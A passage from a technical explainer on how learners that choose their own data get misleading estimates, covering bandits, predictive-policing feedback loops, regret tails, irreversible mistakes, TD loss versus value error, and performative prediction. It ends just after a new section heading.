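More data corrects a learner's estimate of an option only if the data comes from that option. Shin and colleagues show that an option's sample mean converges to its true mean if the number of times it is tried grows without limit, but that growth in the expected number of tries isn't enough. Suppose a learner drops option 1 forever if its first result is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, which happens 5% of the time, and otherwise sticks with it forever. The expected number of tries keeps growing, yet in 5% of runs the average stays wrong however long the learner runs. If an analyst always reports the option with the most tries, its average converges to the true mean, even if the learner has dropped all the others. A dashboard should therefore show the number of tries next to each average.

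A learner's averages can be accurate even if it hasn't looked at good options. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave language models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated protein experiment. They split the final pick's shortfall into selection loss and exploration loss. Selection loss is the gap between the pick and the best candidate the model measured, and exploration loss is the gap between that candidate and the best one overall.

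On an artificial set of candidates, the best of which was worth 8.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% of its measurements for re-tests. It often picked a candidate based on one reading, and its selection loss was 0.38, compared with 0.23 for a simple scripted rule. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements for re-tests. They picked almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but their exploration loss was about 1, compared with 0.67 for the rule.

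With data from a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 tried only 2.4 different candidates per run on average, and its final picks were worth 0.84 on the same scale. Giving the three models a list of untried candidates reduced their re-testing, which suggests that they had trouble coming up with new ones.

Tests where the best option is known can detect this kind of failure directly. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) counts suffix failures, which occur at round t if the learner never picks the best option from round t onward. In real use nobody knows which option is best, so suffix failures can't be counted. But the paper also tracks how often the learner has picked its least-tried option, which can be calculated from any log of choices.

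### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a distribution of how good options tend to be, and stays closer to it when it has little data. This should make it less vulnerable to a bad start. Denrell shows that if the prior is correct, the bias disappears on average. The average belief across many learners then equals the prior mean, whatever rule they use to collect data. This is because a rational learner can't predict which direction its belief will move on average. If it could, it would already have adjusted the belief.

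Even so, most learners end up too pessimistic. In Denrell's example, the true means come from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each learner takes two samples, then ten more if its belief is positive or one more if it is negative. When the rewards have variance 1, 53.4% of learners end with a negative belief, and this rises to 57.7% with variance 5, although the learners know that only half of the true means are negative. Learners with negative beliefs have little data, so their beliefs stay close to 0. Those with positive beliefs have more data and can hold more extreme beliefs, which keeps the average belief at 0.

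More than half of the options on a dashboard of Bayesian estimates may look worse than the prior mean, but the estimates are still calibrated if the prior is correct. For example, among all options with an estimate of −0.3, the true means average −0.3. This calibration doesn't make the learner return to a good option it has dropped.

### When attention produces the evidence

Overestimates correct themselves in a bandit because the signal is an average, and further tries pull it towards the true mean. If the signal is a total, further tries push it up. An overrated option then gets more attention, which produces more records that seem to confirm it deserved the attention.

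Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. They distinguish discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents report. Their simplest model has one officer, two areas and only discovered incidents. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and the share of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of all crime. Each day has three steps:

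1. The system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in area A, or λ_B in area B.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the system adds another ball of that area's colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The model is generous to the software, since officers discover crime at its true rate in both areas.

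Suppose first that the two rates are equal and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first recorded crime is in A, two thirds of the balls are now red. The officer is then twice as likely to go to A as to B, so the next record is also twice as likely to come from A. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which follows a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one of each, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. Collecting more records does not correct this imbalance, even though the two rates are equal.

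Now suppose that the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which means 10/21, or 47.6%, for A. If A's current share of the balls is x, the next ball to enter the urn is red with probability

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

At x = 0.476 this is 0.452, so new balls tend to pull A's share below the correct value. The same happens at every lower value of x, since the formula always gives less than x. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share tends to 0 with probability 1. As it does, a forecast that the next recorded crime will be in B becomes almost always correct, even though A has nearly as much crime as B.

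With rates this close, however, the ratio of red to black balls approaches its limit very slowly. It shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power −1/11, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many records. Over any realistic period, chance in the first few records affects the ratio more than the difference in rates does.

Larger differences between areas and limited memory speed up the process. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed each ball from the model's urn with a probability of 1% per round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the first area received nearly all the patrols, although its correct share was 56.7%.

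Reported incidents reduce the problem because they add balls for both areas wherever the officer goes. If reported incidents count as much as discovered ones, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area a long-run share of 59.9%, only about three percentage points too high. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, regardless of where the police are.

### Correcting the urn

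Ensign and colleagues fix the urn by discarding some of the discovered incidents. After a discovery, the system draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. If 90% of the balls are red, a crime discovered in A enters the record only 10% of the time, while one discovered in B enters it 90% of the time. Each day, the urn then gains a red ball with probability 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1 and a black one with probability 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9. These probabilities are in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the current shares, so the urn converges to the true ratio of the crime rates. Reweighting by propensity uses the same idea, counting each record in inverse proportion to the chance that the officer was there.

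The correction filters the data before the software receives them, so it also works with a program whose internal workings can't be changed. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, with 300 runs of a year each. The shares of patrols fluctuated around the correct value with the filter, but without it they varied wildly between runs and did not settle at that value. Discarding data adds some noise, and the filter discards most from the area with the most patrols.

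The filter corrects only for how often officers visit each area. If officers record offences in A that they would overlook in B, that difference stays in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and that their correction may fail when recorded rates don't match the true rates.

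## What does low regret guarantee over the long run?

A greedy learner can drop a good option after one bad result and never return to it, as the hospital robot did. Better bandit algorithms retry every option from time to time, and their designers usually judge them by their regret. If N_k(T) is the number of times the learner has picked option k in the first T rounds, its cumulative regret is

R(T) = Σ_k N_k(T) Δ_k, with Δ_k = μ* − μ_k,

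where μ* is the highest of the true means. Each pick of option k adds the gap Δ_k, and picking the best option adds nothing.

The learner doesn't know the true means, so it can't observe its regret. It can estimate its regret by putting its recorded averages into the formula instead, as the robot did when it got zero, but the estimate is only as accurate as those averages.

Theorists instead prove in advance how large the regret can get. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each option's average reward, with larger bonuses for options tried less often, and pick the option with the highest total. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) cites a standard result that, with K options, their regret over T rounds stays below a constant times √(KT ln(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses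 δ beforehand. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, even though the learner chooses its own data. The result assumes that each option's mean stays fixed and that extreme rewards are rare. If both assumptions hold, a company that tests adverts this way will eventually get almost as many clicks per visitor as if it had known the best advert from the start.

### How rarely a learner retries a rejected option

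Every try of a worse option adds to the regret, so a learner with low regret can't find out much about the options it rejects. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 how many tries it needs at the very least. Their bound applies to consistent algorithms, for which the expected number of tries of each worse option grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the true means are. (This excludes an algorithm that always picks the same option, which has zero regret if that option happens to be the best.) Over a long run, a consistent algorithm must try a worse option k at least about

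ln T / KL(μ_k, μ*)

times on average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from option k show that its mean is not μ*. For options that either succeed or fail, KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The logarithm comes from weighing a small chance of error against the regret it would cause. If option k were really as good as the best, the probability that n tries would look as poor as its present record would be about e^(−n·KL). Rejecting a good option could add regret proportional to T, so to keep regret low, the learner must keep the probability of this mistake to about 1/T. Setting e^(−n·KL) equal to 1/T gives n = ln T / KL.

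Suppose two options have success rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.0201, so an algorithm that just meets the bound tries the worse option about 690 times in a million rounds and loses only 69 successes out of 500,000. If the worse option had a success rate of 0.1, about 38 tries would be enough. Algorithms that meet the bound exist, and *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) credits Lai and Robbins with the first.

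By round one million, the learner tries the 0.4 option only about once every 20,000 rounds. Suppose that option's success rate now rises to 0.6. If the learner takes 20,000 rounds to notice, it loses 2,000 successes, about 29 times its regret up to then. Its own metrics don't change during this time, because the option it keeps picking still succeeds half the time. Even when it retries the other option, the old results keep that option's average low, and it takes about 690 tries at the new rate to raise the average to 0.5.

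The bounds above don't cover such a change, because they assume fixed mean rewards. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) allows rewards to vary over time, but only if the rewards of all options rise and fall together, so that the best option stays the same.

### Rare runs with very large losses

Expected regret is an average over many possible runs, and a company or hospital may get only one. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms that exactly meet the Lai–Robbins bound. They proved that for normally distributed rewards, and most other continuous ones, the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to losses proportional to T. A loss ten times as large is therefore only about ten times as rare. (This ignores factors that change more slowly than any power of x, so it doesn't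 give the probability itself.)

The options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4 show how such losses arise. Suppose the better option fails on its first n tries. KL-UCB, an algorithm that meets the bound, then does not choose it again until about round 1.67^n, when the growing bonus lifts the option's total above 0.4. After 20 failures in a row, which have a probability of one in a million, the wait lasts until round 27,000, and the learner loses about 2,700 successes. A run with one more failure is half as likely but makes the wait 1.67 times as long. The probability of a loss above x therefore falls roughly as x^(−1.36), which matches Fan and Glynn's formula. The exponent is closer to −1 when the two success rates are closer together.

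The same asymmetry is behind the hot stove effect. The learner needs only about ln T unlucky results to underrate the best option and lose an amount proportional to T. Losing as much by overrating a worse option would take a number of lucky results proportional to T, because each new try corrects the error. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with very large regret, the recorded averages of the worse options are almost certainly accurate. In such a run, the option in use performs as the learner predicts, and the learner's records make its rejection of the best option look correct.

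These rare runs greatly increase the spread of the regret. With normally distributed rewards, the expected regret grows like ln T, but its standard deviation grows nearly as fast as √T, or faster.

Small errors in the assumptions make large losses more likely. If a designer sets up KL-UCB for normal rewards with a variance of 1 but the true variance is 2, expected regret grows about as fast as √T instead of ln T. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the two best options succeed 80% and 70% of the time, and the exponent is −1.34 if results are independent. Suppose instead that the best option succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% of the time after a failure. Its overall success rate is still 80%, but the exponent becomes −0.58 and expected regret grows like a power of T.

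Fan and Glynn show that more exploration helps with both problems. If KL-UCB explores 1 + b times as much, its expected regret grows by that factor and the exponent is −(1 + b) or lower. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, doubling exploration raises the number of tries of the worse option in a million rounds from about 690 to about 1,370 and lowers the exponent from −1.36 to −2.71. For normal rewards, doubling exploration also keeps expected regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

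Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu's 2022 paper proves that no consistent algorithm can make the probability of a loss proportional to T fall at least as fast as e^(−T^γ), for any γ above zero. They therefore design an algorithm that gives up consistency and explores more at the beginning and less towards the end than standard methods do. Its probability of such a loss falls at least as fast as e^(−c√T) for some constant c, but its expected regret can grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Their 2023 paper shows that if the designer knows T and accepts an expected regret of order T^β, the probability of a much larger regret can fall about as fast as e^(−T^β), but no faster.

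Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much harm a bad run would do. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) give the example of a clinical trial, where large regret can mean many patients received the inferior treatment. They extend the upper bounds on tail probabilities to rewards with a known range but no assumed distribution, and to some heavy-tailed rewards.

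### When the environment responds to earlier choices

So far, the learner's choices have had no effect on later rewards. Ordinary regret also has a definition for environments that react, but it can then be misleading. Let ℓ_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the learner's choices up to then. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with

min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a_1, …, a_(t−1), a).

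In each round, this comparison keeps the learner's actual history and replaces only the current choice. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that no real player could achieve this total, because the environment would have reacted to the other choices too. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with

min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a, …, a),

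the loss from playing a in every round, including the environment's reactions.

The proof uses a simple environment. If the learner's first choice is A, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it plays, and if its first choice is B, it never loses anything. A learner that starts with A therefore loses T − 1 over T rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because changing its choice in any later round wouldn't have reduced the loss. Its policy regret is T − 1, because always playing B would have led to no loss. In another environment, starting with B might cause the losses instead, and the learner has no information before its first choice. So no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than T in every environment.

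Minimising ordinary regret can even lead a learner to the wrong choice. Suppose a shop earns 10 a day at full price. A discount adds 1 that day, but customers buy less the next day, so the shop then earns 3 less whatever it charges. On any single day, the discount earns 1 more than full price, so an algorithm with low ordinary regret must end up discounting almost every day. The shop then earns 8 a day instead of 10. The algorithm's policy regret grows by 2 a day, even though its ordinary regret is close to zero.

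Arora and colleagues propose a remedy for environments that react only to the last m choices. The learner keeps each choice for a batch of more than m rounds, and an ordinary bandit algorithm receives only the average loss of each batch. If the shop sets its price for 30 days at a time, it records an average of about 8 in discount months and 9.9 or 10 in full-price months, so the better policy is easy to see. With batches of about T^(1/3) rounds, an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T has policy regret of order T^(2/3). The method doesn't help in the first-choice environment, because that environment's memory has no limit.

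### Mistakes that a learner cannot undo

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect which states (situations) it meets next. Some states are traps that it can't leave. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can only guess. Some definitions of regret compare the agent only with what is still possible from its present state. By these definitions, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

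Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this lenient standard can be dangerous. They consider agents that eventually perform as well as possible from their current situation, in every environment that a computer program could describe. Such an agent must keep trying every sequence of actions, because one more try might bring maximal reward forever. If one of these sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself, unless near-maximal reward forever really is available.

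The theorem concerns a very demanding goal, and an agent can avoid the danger by giving up that goal. For example, a Bayesian agent may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, but it may then miss something good.

An agent may also have a safe way to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Losses have no limit, and an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to the familiar ones, and its average regret per round goes to zero if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because abstaining doesn't reveal the reward the agent would have received for acting.

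Other proposals let the agent ask a mentor, such as a human expert. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to its mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking goes to zero. When asked, the mentor chooses the action instead of only vetoing dangerous ones, since people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger.

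*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that the algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes.

The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues builds on this exception. It measures regret against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so regret includes everything lost by falling into a trap. The agent asks the mentor for advice when its state is too different from those where it has already received advice. Both its regret per round and its rate of asking go to zero, provided that advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states. But low regret doesn't make the agent safe if the mentor's own choices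 are unsafe.

Progress towards independence can also be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a state, the guaranteed rate of asking falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 10, halving that rate takes about four million times as many rounds.

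## Why can an agent's training loss fall while its value estimates stay wrong?

An agent whose actions affect its later situations can't judge an action by its immediate reward alone. A delivery robot that waits for a lift loses half a minute but may save several minutes later. Many agents therefore learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward expected from a state or an action. The training loss mostly measures how consistent these estimates are with each other, so it can be very low even when all of them are far too high.

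Agents usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With the common choice γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts as only 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

Let Q^π(s, a) be the true value of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

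Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γQ^π(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the action that π chooses there. In other words, the value now is the next reward plus the discounted value one step later. Only the true value function satisfies this equation for every state and action.

The agent doesn't know the true values, but it can check its estimate Q against the equation. The Bellman error is the mismatch Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]. A single recorded step gives a sample of it, the temporal-difference (TD) error

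Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′)).

The TD loss is the average of the squared temporal difference (TD) error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) describe it as the standard loss for a critic, the neural network that estimates values.

An ordinary prediction error compares a forecast with an outcome, but the TD error compares it with a target, r + γQ(s′, a′), that includes another forecast by the same learner. Using the learner's own forecasts in the target is called bootstrapping. If γ is 0.99, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and all its estimates are correct, the target is 100, of which 1 is observed reward and 99 is the agent's own estimate.

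### A large error with a small loss

Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value of each room is 100. If the robot estimates 200 for both rooms, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199, so the Bellman error is 1. If it instead estimates 101 for one room and 99 for the other, the targets are 99.01 and 100.99, so the Bellman errors are 1.99 and −1.99. The loss, which is the mean squared Bellman error, is 1 in the first case and 3.96 in the second, although the first estimates are off by 100 and the second by 1.

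Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, derive the general rule. If Δ is the value error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, then

Bellman error at (s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

Value errors with the same sign at successive steps therefore partly cancel in the Bellman error, while those with opposite signs add up. With γ = 0.99, if the average absolute Bellman error along the policy's path is 1, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The errors in the robot's two estimates are at opposite ends of this range.

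Training reduces an error that all states share, but slowly. If the robot replaces every estimate with its target each round, an estimate of 200 becomes 199, then 198.01, and the error takes 69 rounds to halve.

### Which value errors change the agent's choices

Overestimating every state's value by 100 doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because it raises the estimated value of every action equally. The error matters only to someone who uses the estimates themselves, for example to decide whether the robot earns enough to cover its running costs.

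The same error is harmful if it affects only some of the options. Suppose the robot could also move back and forth between two other rooms, earning 1.5 per step, and correctly values this loop at 150. It still prefers the first loop, which it values at 200, and stays there until the updates have halved the error. Its Bellman error never exceeds 1 during this time.

Small errors can also matter if they differ between actions. Some agents choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where a larger β makes them rely more on the critic. If two actions are equally good but the critic rates one 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, an agent with β = 10 picks the overrated one about seven times as often. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives a general bound on this effect, and the bound grows exponentially with β times the largest error.

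*Zero Collapse* (2026) examines such a critic in an agent that bids in auctions. In one training run, bids too low to win had a true value of about 10, and bids just high enough to win had a true value of about 15. Near the point where the agent's performance collapsed, the critic rated the losing bids above the winning ones, so it pushed the agent towards bids that couldn't win. Smaller updates might not have helped, because they could still have moved the policy in the wrong direction.

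### When the data lack some steps

The Bellman equation determines the true values only if it holds for every state and action that the policy can reach. In a minimal example from Fujimoto and colleagues, all rewards are zero, so all true values are zero, and the data contain only one step, from state 0 to state 1. For any C, estimating the value of state 0 as C and state 1 as C/γ gives zero Bellman error on the data. More generally, if the policy can get from a recorded step to one that the data lack, infinitely many wrong value functions fit the data perfectly. The reactor controller had the same problem, since every model on the line a − b = 0.6 fit its log.

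Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether this happens in practice, using five simulated bodies that learn to move, such as a humanoid. For each body, they collected data with increasingly noisy versions of an expert policy. The simulator is deterministic, so the TD error equals the Bellman error.

They compared two ways to learn the expert's values from these data. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) reduces the loss directly and can adjust the estimates on both sides of the equation. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the target fixed while it adjusts the prediction, then updates the target and repeats.

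In all 25 combinations of body and noise level, FQE had a higher Bellman error than BRM but more accurate values. For the humanoid at the highest noise level, the mean squared Bellman error was 0.07 for BRM and 484 for FQE, but BRM's values were off by 63% of the average true value and FQE's by 10%. For HalfCheetah, raising the noise from the lowest to the highest level reduced BRM's Bellman error from 2.02 to 0.09 but increased its value error from 36% to 50%. BRM can lower its Bellman error by changing its value estimate for the next step, which the data may not constrain.

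Missing steps were not the only cause. In another experiment, the data were a single run of 1,000 steps by the expert, with nothing missing. A third method, Monte Carlo regression, fits the estimates to the discounted rewards that actually followed each step. The average absolute errors for HalfCheetah were:

| Method | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| BRM | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 |
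| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The ranking by Bellman error is the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. This was also true for a second body, Hopper, but the two rankings matched for a third, Ant. So a lower Bellman error doesn't reliably indicate either a better or a worse method.

### Acting on the estimates

So far, the policy has been fixed. An agent that is still learning usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, a widely used method, also uses the highest estimate in its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′. Taking the maximum favours actions whose estimates are too high by luck. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate is 1.54 too high on average.

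Bootstrapping then passes this excess from one state to the next. If every state has ten such actions, the estimates match their targets on average only when they are about 152 too high. The average TD error is then zero, so it does not reveal the overestimation.

*Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common remedies. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, so that a chance overestimate in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. TD3 extends the idea to continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, and uses the lower of two critics' estimates. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) instead lowers the target by an amount that depends on the target's uncertainty.

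As in a bandit, trying an overestimated action can correct its estimate, but an action that the agent doesn't try gets no such correction. If the agent uses a neural network, the estimate for that action still changes, because training on other actions changes weights that all the actions share. The network can therefore come to overestimate an action that it once estimated correctly, without any new data on that action.

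### The tandem experiments

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent depends on this correction. They trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. The active agent played and learned from records of its own play. The passive agent had the same type of network with different random starting weights and trained on the same batches of records in the same order. It played only in tests and never learned from those games. Each run lasted 200 million steps.

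The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states, on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training.

Bootstrapping made the overestimates worse but did not cause most of the failure. When the passive agent trained on targets computed by the active agent, it no longer overestimated values compared with the active network, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games.

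In a stricter version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on its games. The data therefore initially came from the copy's own policy, but the copy's play still deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues then replaced the TD loss with Monte Carlo regression, so the target contained no estimates. The error on the recorded actions became small, but the copy's play collapsed completely. A network with new random weights also reached a small error and never played better than chance. The original agent had rarely taken actions it rated lower, so the data contained few examples of them, and the network overestimated the value of some. Measuring value error directly, instead of Bellman error, can therefore still miss wrong estimates if it covers only the actions in the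 data.

More training on the same records made the passive agent worse. It did better when the active agent took more random actions. The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

These are old agents whose memory held only the latest million steps. Ostrovski and colleagues note that earlier work had successfully trained agents on complete records of 200 million steps. In their own tests, a larger memory delayed the decline but mostly didn't prevent it.

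### Poor targets in newer agents

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) used a similar passive network to study more recent agents. They measured the TD error on the training records and on held-out records from the same distribution. For a simulated humanoid that learns to crawl, larger training batches reduced the training error at every network size. But in small networks, with 256 or 512 units per layer, larger batches left the held-out error unchanged or raised it.

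Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it affected small networks more than large ones. Their explanation is that a small network can't adjust its estimate for one situation without disturbing others, so fitting the current targets closely worsens the estimates it uses to compute the next targets.

The passive network's results support this explanation. This network only fit the main network's targets and had no influence on them. The held-out error was high when a small main network produced the targets, even if the passive network was large, but a small passive network could fit a large main network's targets quite well.

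### Choosing a checkpoint

Training produces many versions of a critic, called checkpoints, and developers often choose the one with the lowest TD error. In *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), for example, training stopped at the 50th epoch (pass through the data) because the average TD error was lowest there.

This rule also has a weakness when the outcome of an action is random. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of two floors with equal chance. The robot earns 10 on one floor and nothing on the other, and the run then ends. The true values are 10 and 0 for the two floors and 4.95 for the lift. On each ride, the target for the lift is either 9.9 or 0, so even with the true values the TD error is 4.95 in size, and the mean squared TD error over all steps is about 12. If the robot instead values the floors at 7.5 and 2.5 and the lift still at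 4.95, the loss is about 6, because the lift's two targets are closer together.

This happens because the expected squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, and this variance depends on the critic's own estimates. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that a larger held-out sample doesn't remove the variance term. They instead compare each critic with its rivals. For each pair, they multiply each TD error by the difference between the two critics' estimates and average the products, so random errors in opposite directions cancel. For the robot in the two rooms, with the true values as the rival, this average is 100 for the estimate of 200 and 1.99 for the alternating estimate. The full method also subtracts a penalty for large differences and picks the critic whose worst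 comparison is best.

On 60 test settings for the simulated Hopper, each with 15 critics, choosing a critic by its squared TD error gave an average error of 6.75 in the policy's estimated value, compared with 1.78 for the new method. Both errors were higher with poor coverage than with good data, at 12.02 and 5.26 respectively. On a larger benchmark, the average errors were 73% and 60% of the difference in value between the best and worst policies, which is too high for either rule to be of much use.

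*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reports that a Bellman criterion on held-out data can rank critics differently than value error does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes choosing among critics as difficult even when the data has good coverage. One could train another estimator to judge the critics, but someone would also have to choose that estimator's settings without knowing the true values.

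*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) accepts the criticisms by Fujimoto and colleagues but still defends criteria based on the Bellman equation. It argues that the criteria's poor results are often due to missing coverage, which would hamper any method, and that no clear alternative exists. It also argues that the goal should be a smaller error in the estimated policy value, not a high correlation between Bellman error and value error. The Hopper results fit this view, since the rule that did much better there also uses TD errors, though differently.

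Some developers look at the average value estimate instead of the loss. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) used this average to choose between policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops, and compared it with the actual returns. The critics underestimated the returns, whereas critics trained on fixed data more often overestimate them. The direction of the error can vary between applications, so a modest estimate isn't necessarily accurate.

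### When the loss is a useful diagnostic

The loss is most informative when the data come from the policy being evaluated and all the critics were trained with the same method. Under these conditions, Fujimoto and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.99 between Bellman error and value error for BRM. For FQE, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.81 for four of the five bodies but only 0.11 for the humanoid. When the test data came from a slightly noisy version of the policy, all five correlations for BRM were negative, so lower Bellman error went with less accurate values.

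A very small Bellman error can guarantee that a value estimate is close to correct. With γ = 0.99, the error in an action's estimated value is at most 100 times the average absolute Bellman error over the steps that follow it, with later steps weighted less. If that average is below 0.01, the estimate is correct to within 1. However, the average has to include everything the policy would do, and random outcomes make it hard to measure.

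A loss that keeps growing can reveal that training is unstable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains a classic example from 1995, in which all rewards are zero. Five states lead to a sixth, which leads back to itself, and all six estimates share a weight. If training uses every step equally often and the sixth estimate starts high enough, five updates push the shared weight up for each one that pushes it down. The estimates then grow without limit. With γ = 0.99, the TD error in the sixth state is always 1% of its estimate, so the loss grows too. Training on the policy's own data would avoid this, because the agent would spend most of its time in the sixth state.

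Held-out TD error, as Fu and colleagues use it, can show that batches are too large for the network. It can't detect an error that all states share, since the estimate of 200 for the two rooms would also have a Bellman error of 1 on held-out steps.

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan, 2025) proposes a test that groups states with similar estimates and compares each group's average estimate with its average target. At first, the difference for the two rooms is again only 1. But the method then corrects the estimates, recomputes the targets and repeats, which would eventually bring both rooms to 100. It can't distinguish between states that the critic wrongly gives the same value, and it needs adequate data coverage.

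If the agent can safely act, a more direct check is to run its current policy and add up the discounted rewards. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* uses such Monte Carlo estimates to measure its critics' bias. For the robot in the two rooms, one run of 500 steps would be enough to show that an estimate of 200 is too high, because the discounted rewards would add up to 99.3 and the remaining steps could add only 0.7.

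## Can a deployed predictor look accurate because it changes the outcomes?

One can test an agent's value estimates by running its policy and adding up the rewards. The equivalent test for a forecast is to wait and see what happens. But if people act on the forecast, it may come true for that reason alone. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

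Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. This influence can make the prediction more or less accurate. A video platform puts the videos it expects people to watch at the top of the page, where more people watch them. A navigation app that recommends an empty road fills it with cars, so the trip takes longer than the app predicted. These effects can be large. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first raised clicks by about 21%.

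### Stable and optimal predictors

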